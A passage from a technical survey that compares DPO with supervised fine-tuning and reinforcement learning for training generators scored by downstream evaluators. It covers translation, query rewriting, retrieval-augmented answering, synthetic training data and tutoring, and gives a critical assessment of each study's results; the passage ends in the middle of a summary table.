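Because DPO works from the ratio, it can improve a model even when the winners are worse than what the model already writes. Geng and colleagues removed every response by a strong model from a public preference dataset and trained two Llama models on the rest. SFT on the winners lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. For the 3-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered the score from 57.8 to 54.0 and DPO raised it to 59.0. DPO's gains were small, and most of the gap between the two methods came from the large drops after SFT. *Olmo 3* reports the same contrast with winners from a much stronger source.

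When the winners are good, the quality of the losers matters much less. Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on responses that a reward model had sorted into five grades. With the worst response as the loser, raising the winner from "low" to "best" increased the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. With the best response as the winner, changing the loser from "high" to "worst" raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%. In another test with identical winners, a wider quality gap between winner and loser added 0.8 to 1.4 points. Some of the benefit that other experiments attribute to large gaps may therefore come from better winners, since pairs with large gaps tend to have them.

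The same experiments compared offline DPO, with the best responses as winners and the worst as losers, to SFT on the same winners. DPO scored higher in nine of ten comparisons across two datasets and five benchmarks. On the larger dataset, its lead was only 0.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but 5.1 points on a test of truthfulness.

### When SFT holds its own

Pan and colleagues also kept the best responses as fixed winners and sampled new losers from the model as it trained. DPO then gave almost the same results as SFT on the winners. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 19.0% against 18.7% on one dataset and 37.6% against 35.8% on the other, and accuracy on school mathematics differed by at most 0.2 points.

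This happens because a model's probabilities must add up to 1, so the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over texts the model writes. With a small beta, the DPO weight stays near 0.5 for every pair. The gradients from randomly sampled losers then average to zero, leaving SFT on the winners plus a weak KL penalty. The result doesn't apply to the usual recipe for outcome-derived pairs, where the losers aren't a random sample because the evaluator picks texts that did badly.

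SFT did better than DPO in a test on harder mathematics. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with repeated rounds of SFT. In each round, the current model wrote four solutions to each of 1,024 problems and was trained on the correct ones. Average accuracy on three tests rose from 23.6% to 52.3%, compared with 48.8% for repeated rounds of DPO. A refined version of the SFT method, which corrects for samples from a slightly older model, reached 56.1%, close to the 56.3% of a leading reinforcement-learning method. The DPO run used different training code, so the 3.5-point gap between SFT and DPO may not be due to the loss alone.

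Xiong and colleagues suggest that a wrong final answer may be too coarse a reason to reject a whole solution. The problem with their SFT runs was that the entropy of the model's output fell quickly, so the model explored fewer kinds of solution, and reinforcement learning overtook SFT later in training after a slower start.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) also reports that DPO did worse than SFT on the same prompts, but draws no general conclusion. The rejected responses came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. If none of its responses failed the check, the longest became the rejected one, so some rejected responses may have been good answers.

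### The comparison in translation

*Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues, 2024) directly compares SFT with contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) on translation, using automatic metrics as evaluators. The researchers collected three translations of each of about 20,000 sentences, from the ALMA-13B-LoRA model, GPT-4 and a human translator. They labelled the translation that scored best on a metric the winner and the worst the loser. They then trained ALMA on the winners with SFT, or on the pairs with CPO. CPO drops the reference model from the DPO loss and adds an SFT term for the winner, so the results may not hold for plain DPO.

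In a second version of the experiment, ALMA generated 50 translations of each sentence, and both texts in every pair came from these. The pairs in the table were chosen using xCOMET-QE, a neural network trained to predict human ratings without a reference translation. The other metric, chrF, measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a human reference.

| Training | xCOMET-QE, into English | chrF, into English | xCOMET-QE, out of English | chrF, out of English |
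|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 58.5 | 91.9 | 49.5 |
| SFT, three sources | 89.1 | 59.8 | 92.4 | 50.3 |
| CPO, three sources | 90.0 | 59.8 | 92.8 | 47.7 |
| SFT, ALMA's own texts | 88.5 | 59.1 | 92.2 | 49.4 |
| CPO, ALMA's own texts | 89.4 | 59.5 | 92.7 | 49.0 |

CPO scored higher than SFT on the metric used to choose the pairs, in both directions and with both kinds of data. It also scored higher on a second neural metric. But when the pairs came from three sources, CPO lowered chrF by almost 2 points for translation out of English, whereas SFT on the preferred translations from the same pairs raised it. Neural metrics generally match human judgement better than chrF does, so the fall may only mean that the wording moved away from the references. No people rated these translations, so the experiment doesn't show which metric was right.

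The human translations in the training pairs seem to have caused most of the disagreement. When the team removed them from the pool, CPO raised chrF for translation out of English to 50.7, though it improved xCOMET-QE less. When the human translation was the winner in every pair, CPO lowered xCOMET-QE for translation into English from 87.8 to 82.0, while SFT on those translations raised it slightly. Choosing pairs by chrF also made the human translation the winner every time, and CPO then did much worse even on chrF. In both cases, the winner and loser always had different authors, so the model may have learned to imitate superficial marks of human authorship.

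Using ALMA's own translations also let Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues adjust the quality of both the preferred and the rejected translation in each pair. Results were best when the preferred translation scored about 5% higher than the model's normal output and the rejected one about 10% lower. Training on such pairs matched the results from three sources without the large fall in chrF.

### How often should the model write new samples?

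*Offline* training uses texts sampled and scored once, before training begins. *Online* training samples and scores new texts from the current model at every step. *Semi-online* training does this every few steps and reuses the stored texts in between.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared these three versions of DPO with one another and with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. In GRPO, the generator writes a group of $N$ texts for each input, and the evaluator gives each a reward $r_i$. The advantage of a text is its reward minus the group's average:

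$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

Training makes texts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the advantage. If one of four solutions is correct, it has an advantage of 0.75 and the other three have −0.25 each. The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. PPO uses an extra network to estimate the expected reward, and GRPO replaces this estimate with the group average. GRPO also limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the loss, and includes a KL penalty in the loss.

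For the mathematics experiment, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition-style problems with answers that a program could check. For DPO, they paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. The table gives accuracy on three tests, averaged over 50 attempts at each problem.

| Training | Math500 (%) | NuminaMath (%) | AMC23 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
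| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, new samples every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, new samples every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half the gain of online DPO on Math500. The four methods that used new samples finished within 2 points of one another, with standard errors of just over 1 point, so their order means little. Refreshing the samples every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing them every step.

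In the second experiment, the same model learned to answer 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model scored the responses, and DPO paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Two OpenAI models then judged the results on standard sets of prompts:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 as judge (%) | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
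| DPO, new samples every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new samples every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

New samples helped here too, but the evidence is weaker than in mathematics because language models both scored the training responses and evaluated the final ones. Responses also grew longer during training, since the reward model tends to give longer responses higher scores. The AlpacaEval figures correct for length, and the team used a length-adjusted reward to choose which version of each model to test, but neither step guarantees that people would prefer the answers.

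Online DPO on these prompts alone improved conversation but also lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both kinds of task together raised accuracy to 57.3% and the win rate on AlpacaEval, this time with GPT-4o as judge, from 32.0% to 65.6%.

Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO training runs sometimes diverged suddenly, and that responses on mathematics could become very short if the reference model stayed fixed. In the conversation experiment, refreshing the samples only every 100 steps made training too unstable to use. Adding a likelihood term for the winner did not help, which the team attributes to the winners' log-probabilities not having fallen much without it.

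### Why old pairs lose their value

As the model trains, the old pairs become less representative of the texts it writes. In the bridge example, the model at first writes the keyword rewrite three times in ten, so a pair that prefers it to the misreading is useful. After some training, nearly every query is some kind of keyword rewrite. The model then needs to learn which keywords to include, but the old dataset may contain no pair that shows this. Offline training keeps lowering the probability of a misreading that the model no longer writes.

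The model may also pick up new faults. If it starts putting thirty keywords into every query, the old pairs can't show that such queries retrieve the wrong passages. New samples would include these queries, which would rank poorly on their search results.

However, old samples are only part of the reason that offline DPO falls behind. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) found that the online versions of DPO and two other methods had 1.3 to 1.6 times the win rate of the offline versions. It then closed this gap without new samples by making two changes to offline training. It updated the reference model at every step to match the trained model one step earlier, and it clipped the ratio between each token's probabilities under the two models to a range from 0.22 to 4.48. Updating the reference model contributed most of the gain, but it was not enough without the clipping.

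Liu and colleagues derive their method from prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. They didn't measure how people perceive a language model's output, so the experiments support the method better than the explanation from prospect theory. The results also depend on the data, and were clearly worse with the quarter of the responses to which the starting model assigned the lowest probability.

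These findings make the results of Lanchantin and colleagues harder to interpret, because some of their runs updated the reference model along with the samples. Another drawback of updating the reference model is that beta then restrains only the change since the last update, so the trained model can move far from its starting point in many small steps.

### What theory predicts about DPO and reinforcement learning

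*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with RLHF, which first learns a reward model. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, how the two methods compare depends on whether the reward model can express the true reward and whether the generator can express the ideal distribution over texts.

| | Adequate reward model | Limited reward model |
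|---|---|---|
| Adequate generator | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
| Limited generator | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

Online sampling doesn't always help. If the generator is too limited but the reward model isn't, in some cases online DPO does no better than offline DPO and both do worse than RLHF. If both models are limited in the same way, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO.

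Writing a good text is harder than scoring one. A reward model gives a finished text one number, whereas a generator must choose each token with regard to how all the possible continuations would turn out. Shi and colleagues show that this can also make DPO less efficient than reward learning when data is limited. In an artificial task, outputs have two tokens and the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features of the text. With $n$ pairs, the error of the best reward-learning method shrinks roughly as $k \log d / n$, whereas the error of DPO shrinks no faster than $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

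Small experiments with GPT-2 matched these predictions. RLHF did better when the researchers froze half of the generator's layers, and DPO did better when they restricted the reward model instead.

When a program scores the texts, reinforcement learning can use the scores directly, without learning a reward model. This case falls in the left-hand column of the table, where DPO can at best match reinforcement learning. The mathematics experiment fits this prediction, since online DPO matched GRPO but didn't clearly beat it. The theory concerns the reward that the evaluator assigns, so neither method has an advantage if that reward measures the true goal poorly.

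### When each downstream run is slow or expensive

The case for offline DPO is strongest when scoring a text requires running a long process. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent, a model that answers difficult questions by searching the web over many steps. They first tried GRPO. Fifty training steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. Bursts of searches also risked exceeding the search services' limits.

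They then trained the final agent entirely offline, starting with SFT on 33,000 successful research sessions. The resulting model attempted each new task several times, and a language model scored the attempts on logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. They paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. DPO on these pairs raised the scores on all six benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.9 points. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, the score rose from 47.6 to 51.5.

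The DPO stage had additional data, so this is not a fair test of DPO against SFT. It also doesn't show that offline training is as good as reinforcement learning. WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, scored higher than OffSeeker on three of the six benchmarks, including a Chinese browsing test (31.8 against 26.6). On that test, reinforcement learning raised the score of WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, from 28.3 to 44.1, while DPO raised OffSeeker's by 2.4 points.

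Zhou and colleagues put the search fees of offline training at zero, but this leaves out the searches needed to create the data. Making 21,000 pairs at four per task takes at least 21,000 attempts. At their own rates of 15 searches per attempt and $1 per thousand searches, those attempts cost at least $315, almost as much as the 50 steps of GRPO. Offline training saves money because a developer can pay for the searches once and reuse the pairs to try different values of beta or the learning rate, whereas every new GRPO run needs new searches.

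Semi-online training is a good compromise when runs are slow but can be done in parallel. If scoring a batch takes an hour regardless of its size, 1,500 steps of online training require 1,500 hours of waiting, while refreshing the samples every 100 steps reduces this to 15 hours. But if the developer pays for each run, refreshing less often saves money only if each scored text is used in more than one step.

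## Does it work when another system or a person uses the text?

In the mathematics and translation experiments, the evaluator scored the same text that a user would read. But many generated texts are used to do something else. A search engine uses a query to find a passage, a smaller model learns from a training example, and a student uses a comment to revise an essay. DPO improved the main result in all the cases below, but some had much weaker baselines than others. In some cases, the same evaluator supplied the training labels and graded the trained generator.

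### Rewriting search queries

Yoon and colleagues' method, RetPO (retriever's preference optimisation), starts with texts from GPT-4 instead of the generator itself. GPT-4 wrote up to 25 versions of each question in a conversation. Some were plain rewrites, some followed a short plan of what to ask, and some included a guess at the answer. The team ran every version through an unchanged search engine and recorded the rank of the passage that the dataset marks as correct. This produced over 410,000 scored rewrites from 12,000 conversations.

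Llama 2 7B then learned from these scores in two stages. SFT used up to five of the best-ranked rewrites of each question. DPO used random pairs of rewrites with different ranks, as long as the passage ranked high enough with the better rewrite. One version learned from BM25, a search method that matches words, and another from ANCE, which compares numerical representations of meaning. The table shows results with BM25 on TopiOCQA, a set of conversations that sometimes change topic abruptly. Reciprocal ranks in this part of the report run from 0 to 100.

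| Rewriter | Average reciprocal rank | Right passage in the top 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 18.5 | 35.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, SFT on GPT-4's rewrites | 19.0 | 35.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, SFT on the best-ranked rewrites | 23.4 | 41.6 |
| The same, then DPO | 28.3 | 48.3 |

Using the search results to choose the SFT targets added 4.4 points, although the pool of targets was also more varied. Using them for DPO added another 4.9 points, but the comparison doesn't include a longer SFT stage, which might have achieved part of that gain.

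On QReCC, another set of conversations, human rewrites scored 41.3 with ANCE and the trained model scored 44.0, but trying all 25 of GPT-4's versions and keeping the best one for each question would have scored 73.6. Some of that gap is luck that no training could reproduce, since the best of 25 attempts overstates how good a typical attempt is. The trained model also has to write a single query before any search takes place.

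The two versions of the model wrote in different styles. The original questions averaged 7 words. Rewrites from the ANCE version averaged 16 words, while those from the BM25 version averaged 22, and 60% of the BM25 version's rewrites had several sentences. A long query with a guessed answer suits BM25 because it has more words that might appear in the passage. Models usually did best with the search method that had supplied their training labels, but the longer style was also useful with ANCE on TopiOCQA, where the BM25 version beat the ANCE version.

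### Scoring a query by the answer it leads to

RetPO needs a marked passage for every training question. AdaQR, the method in *Adaptive Query Rewriting*, needs only the answer from the conversation. Its developers gave Mistral-7B a short SFT stage on about 4,000 rewrites by OpenAI models and then sampled three rewrites of each question from it. The search engine retrieves the top five passages for each rewrite $r$. A separate copy of Mistral-7B, without the fine-tuning, then scores the rewrite by how well those passages predict the answer $a$:

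$$e(r) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} P(p_k \mid r)\, \log p(a \mid H, q, p_k)$$

Here $H$ is the conversation so far, $q$ is the user's original question and $p_k$ is the passage at position $k$. The weights $P(p_k \mid r)$ are the search engine's scores, rescaled to add up to 1. The scoring model receives the original question instead of the rewrite, so the generator can't pass it a guess through the rewrite.

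The paper calls $e(r)$ the marginal probability of the answer, but the formula averages log-probabilities, which can change which rewrite scores highest. Suppose two rewrites of the bridge question each retrieve two passages, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. The first rewrite retrieves the right passage, which gives the answer a log-probability of −2, and an irrelevant one, which gives it −6. Its score is $0.7 \times (-2) + 0.3 \times (-6) = -3.2$. The second rewrite retrieves two vaguely related passages, each of which gives the answer −3, so it scores −3.0 and wins. If the formula averaged the probabilities and then took the logarithm, the first rewrite would win, with −2.35 against −3.0. AdaQR therefore penalises irrelevant passages quite heavily.

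The table compares three sources of labels for the DPO stage by the average reciprocal rank of the marked passages. AdaQR did not use these passages to build its own preference pairs.

| Test | SFT only | DPO, marked passages | DPO, answer probability | DPO, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC, BM25 | 45.9 | 51.9 | 52.3 | 50.5 |
| QReCC, ANCE | 41.2 | 45.5 | 45.3 | 45.5 |
| TopiOCQA, BM25 | 17.7 | 20.5 | 20.3 | 16.8 |
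| TopiOCQA, ANCE | 33.4 | 37.5 | 38.1 | 29.0 |

The answer's probability worked about as well as human-marked passages. The last column uses the shortcut from *CONQRR*, which picks the passage by word overlap with the answer. On QReCC, where answers often repeat the passage's wording, this shortcut finds 82% of the marked passages and DPO does well. On TopiOCQA, where answers are worded freely, DPO with the same shortcut left the rewriter worse than SFT alone. All three columns used the same training loss, so whether DPO helped depended on the evaluator.

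SFT used only about a tenth of the training questions, so part of DPO's advantage comes from extra data. The developers also repeated the SFT stage with human rewrites of the same questions. After SFT, the model trained on human rewrites scored only 35.5 on QReCC with BM25, while the one trained on ChatGPT's rewrites scored 45.9. DPO raised these scores to 51.9 and 52.3, almost eliminating the difference between poor and good references.

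DPO also helped a rewriter adapt to a new dataset. After supervised fine-tuning on QReCC, a model scored 25.6 on TopiOCQA with the ANCE retriever. DPO on TopiOCQA questions raised this to 36.0 without using any labelled passages or reference rewrites from that dataset.

*Retrieval-Feedback-Driven Distillation and Preference Alignment for Efficient LLM-based Query Expansion* (2026) trains a generator to add a helpful paragraph to a query. It uses SFT first, then DPO on pairs of expansions, ordered by how high each one ranks the relevant documents. *Multi-Faceted Self-Consistent Preference Alignment for Query Rewriting in Conversational Search* (2026) adds a prefix to each training pair to mark which kind of preference it represents. A developer can then use the prefixes to get several different rewrites from one model.

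*SPARC-RAG* (2026) reports some of the largest gains. For a 7-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the share of relevant paragraphs found from 18.7% to 54.8% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, but only from 58.8% to 61.1% on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. These figures may overstate DPO's effect, because the baseline was the untuned model rather than one with SFT, and the comparison covers only questions for which the tuned model ran a second search.

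### A shared test for half-remembered things

Most of these developers chose their own tests, but the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) sets common tasks for many teams. In its 2025 "tip of the tongue" task, systems must identify something, such as a film, from a vague description by a person who has forgotten its name. *UFMG at TREC 2025* (Nader and Santos, 2025) describes an entry that used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite the descriptions.

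They sorted the rewrites of each description by whether the target ranked higher or lower than with the original wording. They paired every improved rewrite, as the winner, with every worsened one, and also paired the improved rewrites with each other. A second set of pairs came from a reranker, which scored the similarity between each rewrite and the paragraphs of the target document. One description could therefore produce dozens of pairs, which was useful because few examples with known answers exist.

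| Rewriter | Official score (NDCG) | Target in the top 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the best rewrite | 0.164 | 12.4 |
| DPO, with a separate model for films | 0.222 | 19.0 |
| DPO, one approach for all topics | 0.246 | 20.6 |
| Best of the three, chosen by GPT-5-nano | 0.277 | 23.8 |

NDCG gives more credit the closer the target is to the top of the results. The imitation run used prompt tuning, which learns a prefix for the input without changing the model's weights. The DPO run changed the weights through small add-on matrices, so the gap between the two runs is not due to the loss alone. The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, since both systems handled films separately.

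The retriever and reranker that supplied the labels were also used in the final system, so the test doesn't show whether the rewrites would help a different search engine. But the task's organisers set the same queries and scoring for all teams. The combined system came 10th of 32 runs, and the best DPO run came 12th. Even the combined system ranked the target outside the top five for about three in four descriptions.

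### Answering from documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses a model to read the documents that a query retrieves and write an answer. In *RAG-DDR*, Li, Mei and colleagues (2024) trained such a system on the quality of its final answers. One module reads each retrieved document and decides whether to keep it, and a second answers the question from the documents that remain.

To score one module's output, the method runs the rest of the system on that output and compares the final answer with a reference. A decision to keep a document gets the score of the answer it leads to. The answering module comes last, so its answers are scored directly. For each question, it wrote answers with and without the documents, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Including both kinds of answer was meant to teach the model when to rely on its own memory.

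The SFT baseline, RA-DIT, used the same training questions and settings but learned to reproduce the reference answers. The table gives accuracy after one round of DPO on both modules.

| Test | MiniCPM-2.4B, SFT (%) | MiniCPM-2.4B, DPO (%) | Llama 3 8B, SFT (%) | Llama 3 8B, DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 41.8 | 47.0 | 46.2 | 50.7 |
| TriviaQA | 78.6 | 82.7 | 87.4 | 88.2 |
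| HotpotQA | 26.1 | 32.5 | 34.9 | 37.3 |
| T-REx | 25.2 | 32.6 | 41.7 | 37.3 |

DPO did better than SFT in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Llama 3 8B on T-REx, a test of single facts, where SFT stayed ahead even after a second round of DPO. None of the four test sets appeared in the training data, so the gains carried over to new kinds of question, although the same sort of automatic check produced both the training labels and the grades.

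Part of the difference may come from answer length. SFT made the answers much shorter, while DPO left them close to their original length. When the answer limit rose from 32 to 4,096 tokens, the two-round Llama model's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 52.1% to 58.0%. A longer answer is more likely to include the reference answer, even if the model doesn't understand the documents any better.

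Li and colleagues also trained each module separately, which directly measures how much an intermediate text matters. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, training only the module that filters documents raised accuracy from 46.2% to 46.8%. Training only the answering module raised it to 50.2%, and training both raised it to 50.7%. In a larger system with a third module that summarised the documents, training the summariser as well as the answering module added 1 point on Natural Questions and changed the other five scores by at most half a point.

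Almost all of the gain therefore came from the module that writes the final answer, not from the modules that write for another module. The filter only outputs yes or no for each document, so it has little room to improve. The summariser writes ordinary text, so this doesn't explain its result. Perhaps the answering module, which was trained first, could already handle mediocre summaries. If so, developers should check how much an intermediate text affects the final result before training a model to write it.

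### Texts that train another model

Neural search engines need many queries with matching documents for training. A language model can write a query for each document, but many of these queries fit other documents just as well. *Aligning Web Query Generation with Ranking Objectives via Direct Preference Optimization* (Coelho, Martins and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to make the queries more specific. The generator was a Llama 3 model already trained with SFT on queries written by GPT-4. It wrote five queries for each of 100,000 web pages, and a reranker scored how well each query matched its page. In another version, GPT-3.5 picked the best and worst of the five.

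To test whether the queries could train a good search engine, the team generated 250,000 queries before DPO and another 250,000 after it. They discarded any query whose own page was not among the top 100 results, then trained a new half-billion-parameter search model on what remained of each set.

| Query generator | Queries kept | Average reciprocal rank on MS MARCO | Right page in the top 1,000 (%) |
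|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 156,000 (62%) | 16.4 | 59.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 231,000 (92%) | 26.3 | 74.9 |

MS MARCO is a standard web search test. The generator never trained on results from the new search model, so the reranker's preferences carried over to a different system with a different task. However, the search model had 48% more training examples after DPO, and the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of more queries from that of better ones. To separate the two, a developer could train the search model on 156,000 queries from each generator.

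The style of the queries also changed. A full question about how to adjust the idle speed of a 2003 Toyota Tacoma with a 2.4-litre engine became "Adjusting idle on 2003 Toyota Tacoma". The shorter version looks more like what a person would type into a search box, which may explain some of the improvement.

A reranker's score is an indirect sign that a text will make good training data. Li, Yu and Xiong (2024), in *Montessori-Instruct*, measured the effect on the learner itself. Their generator, or teacher, writes instructions and responses for training a student model. They scored each example $x$ by its *local data influence*:

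$$I(x) = L(\text{student before}) - L(\text{student after one step on } x)$$

$L$ is the student's average loss on a fixed set of good instructions and responses, used as a quick test. Suppose one training step on the first example lowers the student's loss from 1.500 to 1.496, giving that example an influence of 0.004. The researchers then restore the original student and take one step on the second example, which raises the loss to 1.503, an influence of −0.003. If the teacher wrote both instructions from the same prompt, the first becomes the winner and the second the loser.

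In the experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct was the teacher and the base version of Llama 3 8B was the student. Instructions with positive influence included planning the delivery of a package across a busy city. Those with negative influence included a simple translation and a request to explain artificial intelligence in 100 words. The team trained the teacher with DPO on 6,792 pairs and used it to write 10,000 new examples for the student.

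| Source of the student's training data | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher before DPO | 50.0 | 6.49 |
| GPT-4o | 55.0 | 5.92 |
| Teacher after one round of DPO | 54.9 | 6.90 |
| Teacher after two rounds | 56.8 | 7.09 |

The win rates are corrected for length and compare each student with the one in the first row, whose rate is therefore exactly 50%. GPT-4 Turbo judged both tests. On five tests with fixed answers, two rounds raised scores by at most 1.3 points, and the score for graduate-level science fell slightly. So the better data mostly improved conversation, or at least GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of it.

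The teacher had no SFT baseline. The closest alternative was to show the untrained teacher the most influential examples and ask for more like them, which gave a win rate of only 50.6%. Keeping DPO but replacing influence with GPT-4o's ratings of the examples gave 53.4%, compared with 54.9% for influence after one round. So the student's loss was a slightly better training signal than a judge model's ratings.

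The team measured the influence of each example separately, so ten nearly identical examples could all have a positive influence, although the last nine would teach the student little. Influence also depends on what the student has already learned, and the share of helpful examples fell as training went on. The team therefore measured influence again on the updated student for the second round.

Li and colleagues also tested the teacher's data on four other students, models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different families. The teacher had trained on the influence scores of a student with 1.1 billion parameters, but all four models did better with its data than with data from the untrained teacher. This is good evidence that the teacher had not merely learned the quirks of one student. It also means that a developer can measure influence on a small model, with less compute.

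### Tutoring and writing feedback

A human student can't be reset after one training step to try another example. Experiments on teaching people have therefore used simulated students. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write the tutor's next message in a conversation about a mathematics problem. The candidate messages came from human tutors, GPT-4o and two Llama models. Each received the score

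$$s = \lambda y + (1 - \lambda) r$$

where $y$ is the predicted probability that the student will answer the next question correctly, and $r$ is GPT-4o's overall rating of the message, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The rating takes into account whether the message is accurate, identifies the error, gives a useful hint, withholds the final answer and encourages the student. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a message with a perfect rating and a predicted probability of 0.84 scores 0.92, while one with the same rating and a probability of 0.59 scores about 0.80. The team formed a preference pair when the gap was larger than 0.1.

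| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct reply | GPT-4o's rating (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama, SFT on human tutors | 0.47 | 4.73 |
| Llama, SFT on GPT-4o's messages | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| The same, then DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

The two evaluators that chose the training pairs also produced these figures. The increase from 0.47 to 0.65 shows that DPO can optimise the prediction, but it is weak evidence of better teaching. Scarlatos and colleagues found that the model raised the prediction mainly by setting smaller, more concrete tasks. In one conversation about profit on boxes of strawberries, GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked the student to recalculate the total, while the trained tutor asked the student to divide $50 by 2. Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, but an easier question also raises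 the chance of a correct reply even if the student learns nothing. The rating limits this to some extent, because messages that help the student make progress score higher.

The predictor has an AUC of 0.76, so 76% of the time it gives a higher probability to a turn with a correct reply than to one with an incorrect reply. A predictor could do fairly well at this just by recognising strong students and easy problems. Those are the same for every candidate message in a preference pair, so the AUC doesn't establish that the predictor can compare two messages to the same student. The test conversations also used GPT-3.5 as the student.

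Two university students then compared messages from human tutors, GPT-4o and the trained model at 50 points in the conversations, without knowing the source of each. They ranked the messages by how likely each was to lead to a correct reply. The trained model had the best average rank, 1.75 against about 2.1 for each of the others, and the highest rating for teaching quality. Both differences were statistically significant. But the students hardly agreed on how to rank individual messages. Their rank correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

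Written feedback on an essay is easier to assess, because the student's revision shows its effect. For *Closing the Loop*, Nair, Tan and colleagues (2024) collected 363 essays from an economics course, each with comments by three classmates and the writer's revised version. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 291 of these revisions to simulate the student. They trained a second Llama 3 8B to write feedback, first with SFT on the classmates' comments and then with DPO. For each essay, this model wrote several sets of comments, the simulated student revised the essay once for each set, and GPT-4 graded the revisions by the course's own criteria. The comments that led to the best and worst revisions formed a preference pair. The team repeated this for three rounds.

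Because the generator might learn to exploit the simulated student, the main tests used a different simulator, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. The trained model's feedback led to better simulated revisions than feedback from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with example comments in the prompt. A language model also rated the feedback on teaching qualities that the training had not targeted, such as whether it encourages students to find improvements themselves. The best version averaged 72.4 on these qualities, compared with 63.1 after SFT alone and 72.5 for GPT-4.

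GPT-4 still graded the revisions in both training and testing, so changing the simulator changed only half of the evaluator. To validate the grader, Nair and colleagues compared its scores with those of the course's instructors and found a mean squared error of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1. This corresponds to a typical error of 0.29, though they describe it as close agreement. If the instructors' scores were spread evenly over the scale, always guessing 0.5 would do about as well. The error might be harmless if GPT-4 were simply stricter or more lenient than the instructors. DPO uses only the order of the revisions, so a rank correlation would be more informative.

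### What can a simulated student establish?

A simulated student can respond to several different comments from exactly the same starting point, which no real student can do. This makes it useful for rejecting comments that are too vague to act on, and for choosing which of many versions to test with people. It doesn't have to write as well as a real student to be useful, as long as the better comment usually leads to the better revision for both.

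This may not always hold. In a close reading of ten essays, real students made an average of 4.5 changes per essay that followed the feedback and 1.4 that went beyond it. Depending on the settings, the Llama simulator averaged between 1.1 and 3.6 changes that followed the feedback, and the GPT-3.5 simulator never averaged more than 1.9. A comment asking for a difficult but valuable reorganisation may therefore score lower than one asking for a quick correction, because the simulator can't carry out the reorganisation. Both simulators also learned from the same 291 essays, so agreement between them doesn't rule out shared mistakes.

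Tutors most want students to solve later problems without help. Even a perfect imitation of a student's next reply or revision would not show whether they can, because a student can answer a very small question correctly, or improve an essay with ideas supplied in the comments, without learning to work alone. Measuring learning requires a later test without the tutor, and Scarlatos and colleagues name long-term outcomes and trials with real students as the next steps.

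Records of what real authors did after reading comments exist wherever people revise their work after a review, and they could replace some of the simulation. However, they cover only the comments that the authors received, so scoring a new comment from the generator still requires a prediction. They also don't measure how useful each comment was. An author may correct a misspelt name within a minute and leave a serious flaw in the argument because repairing it would take a month.

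### Comparing the gains

The units differ too much to rank the applications by the size of their gains, but we can compare how well each experiment supports its result.

| Application | Baseline | Baseline → DPO | Source of the training labels | Check beyond those labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
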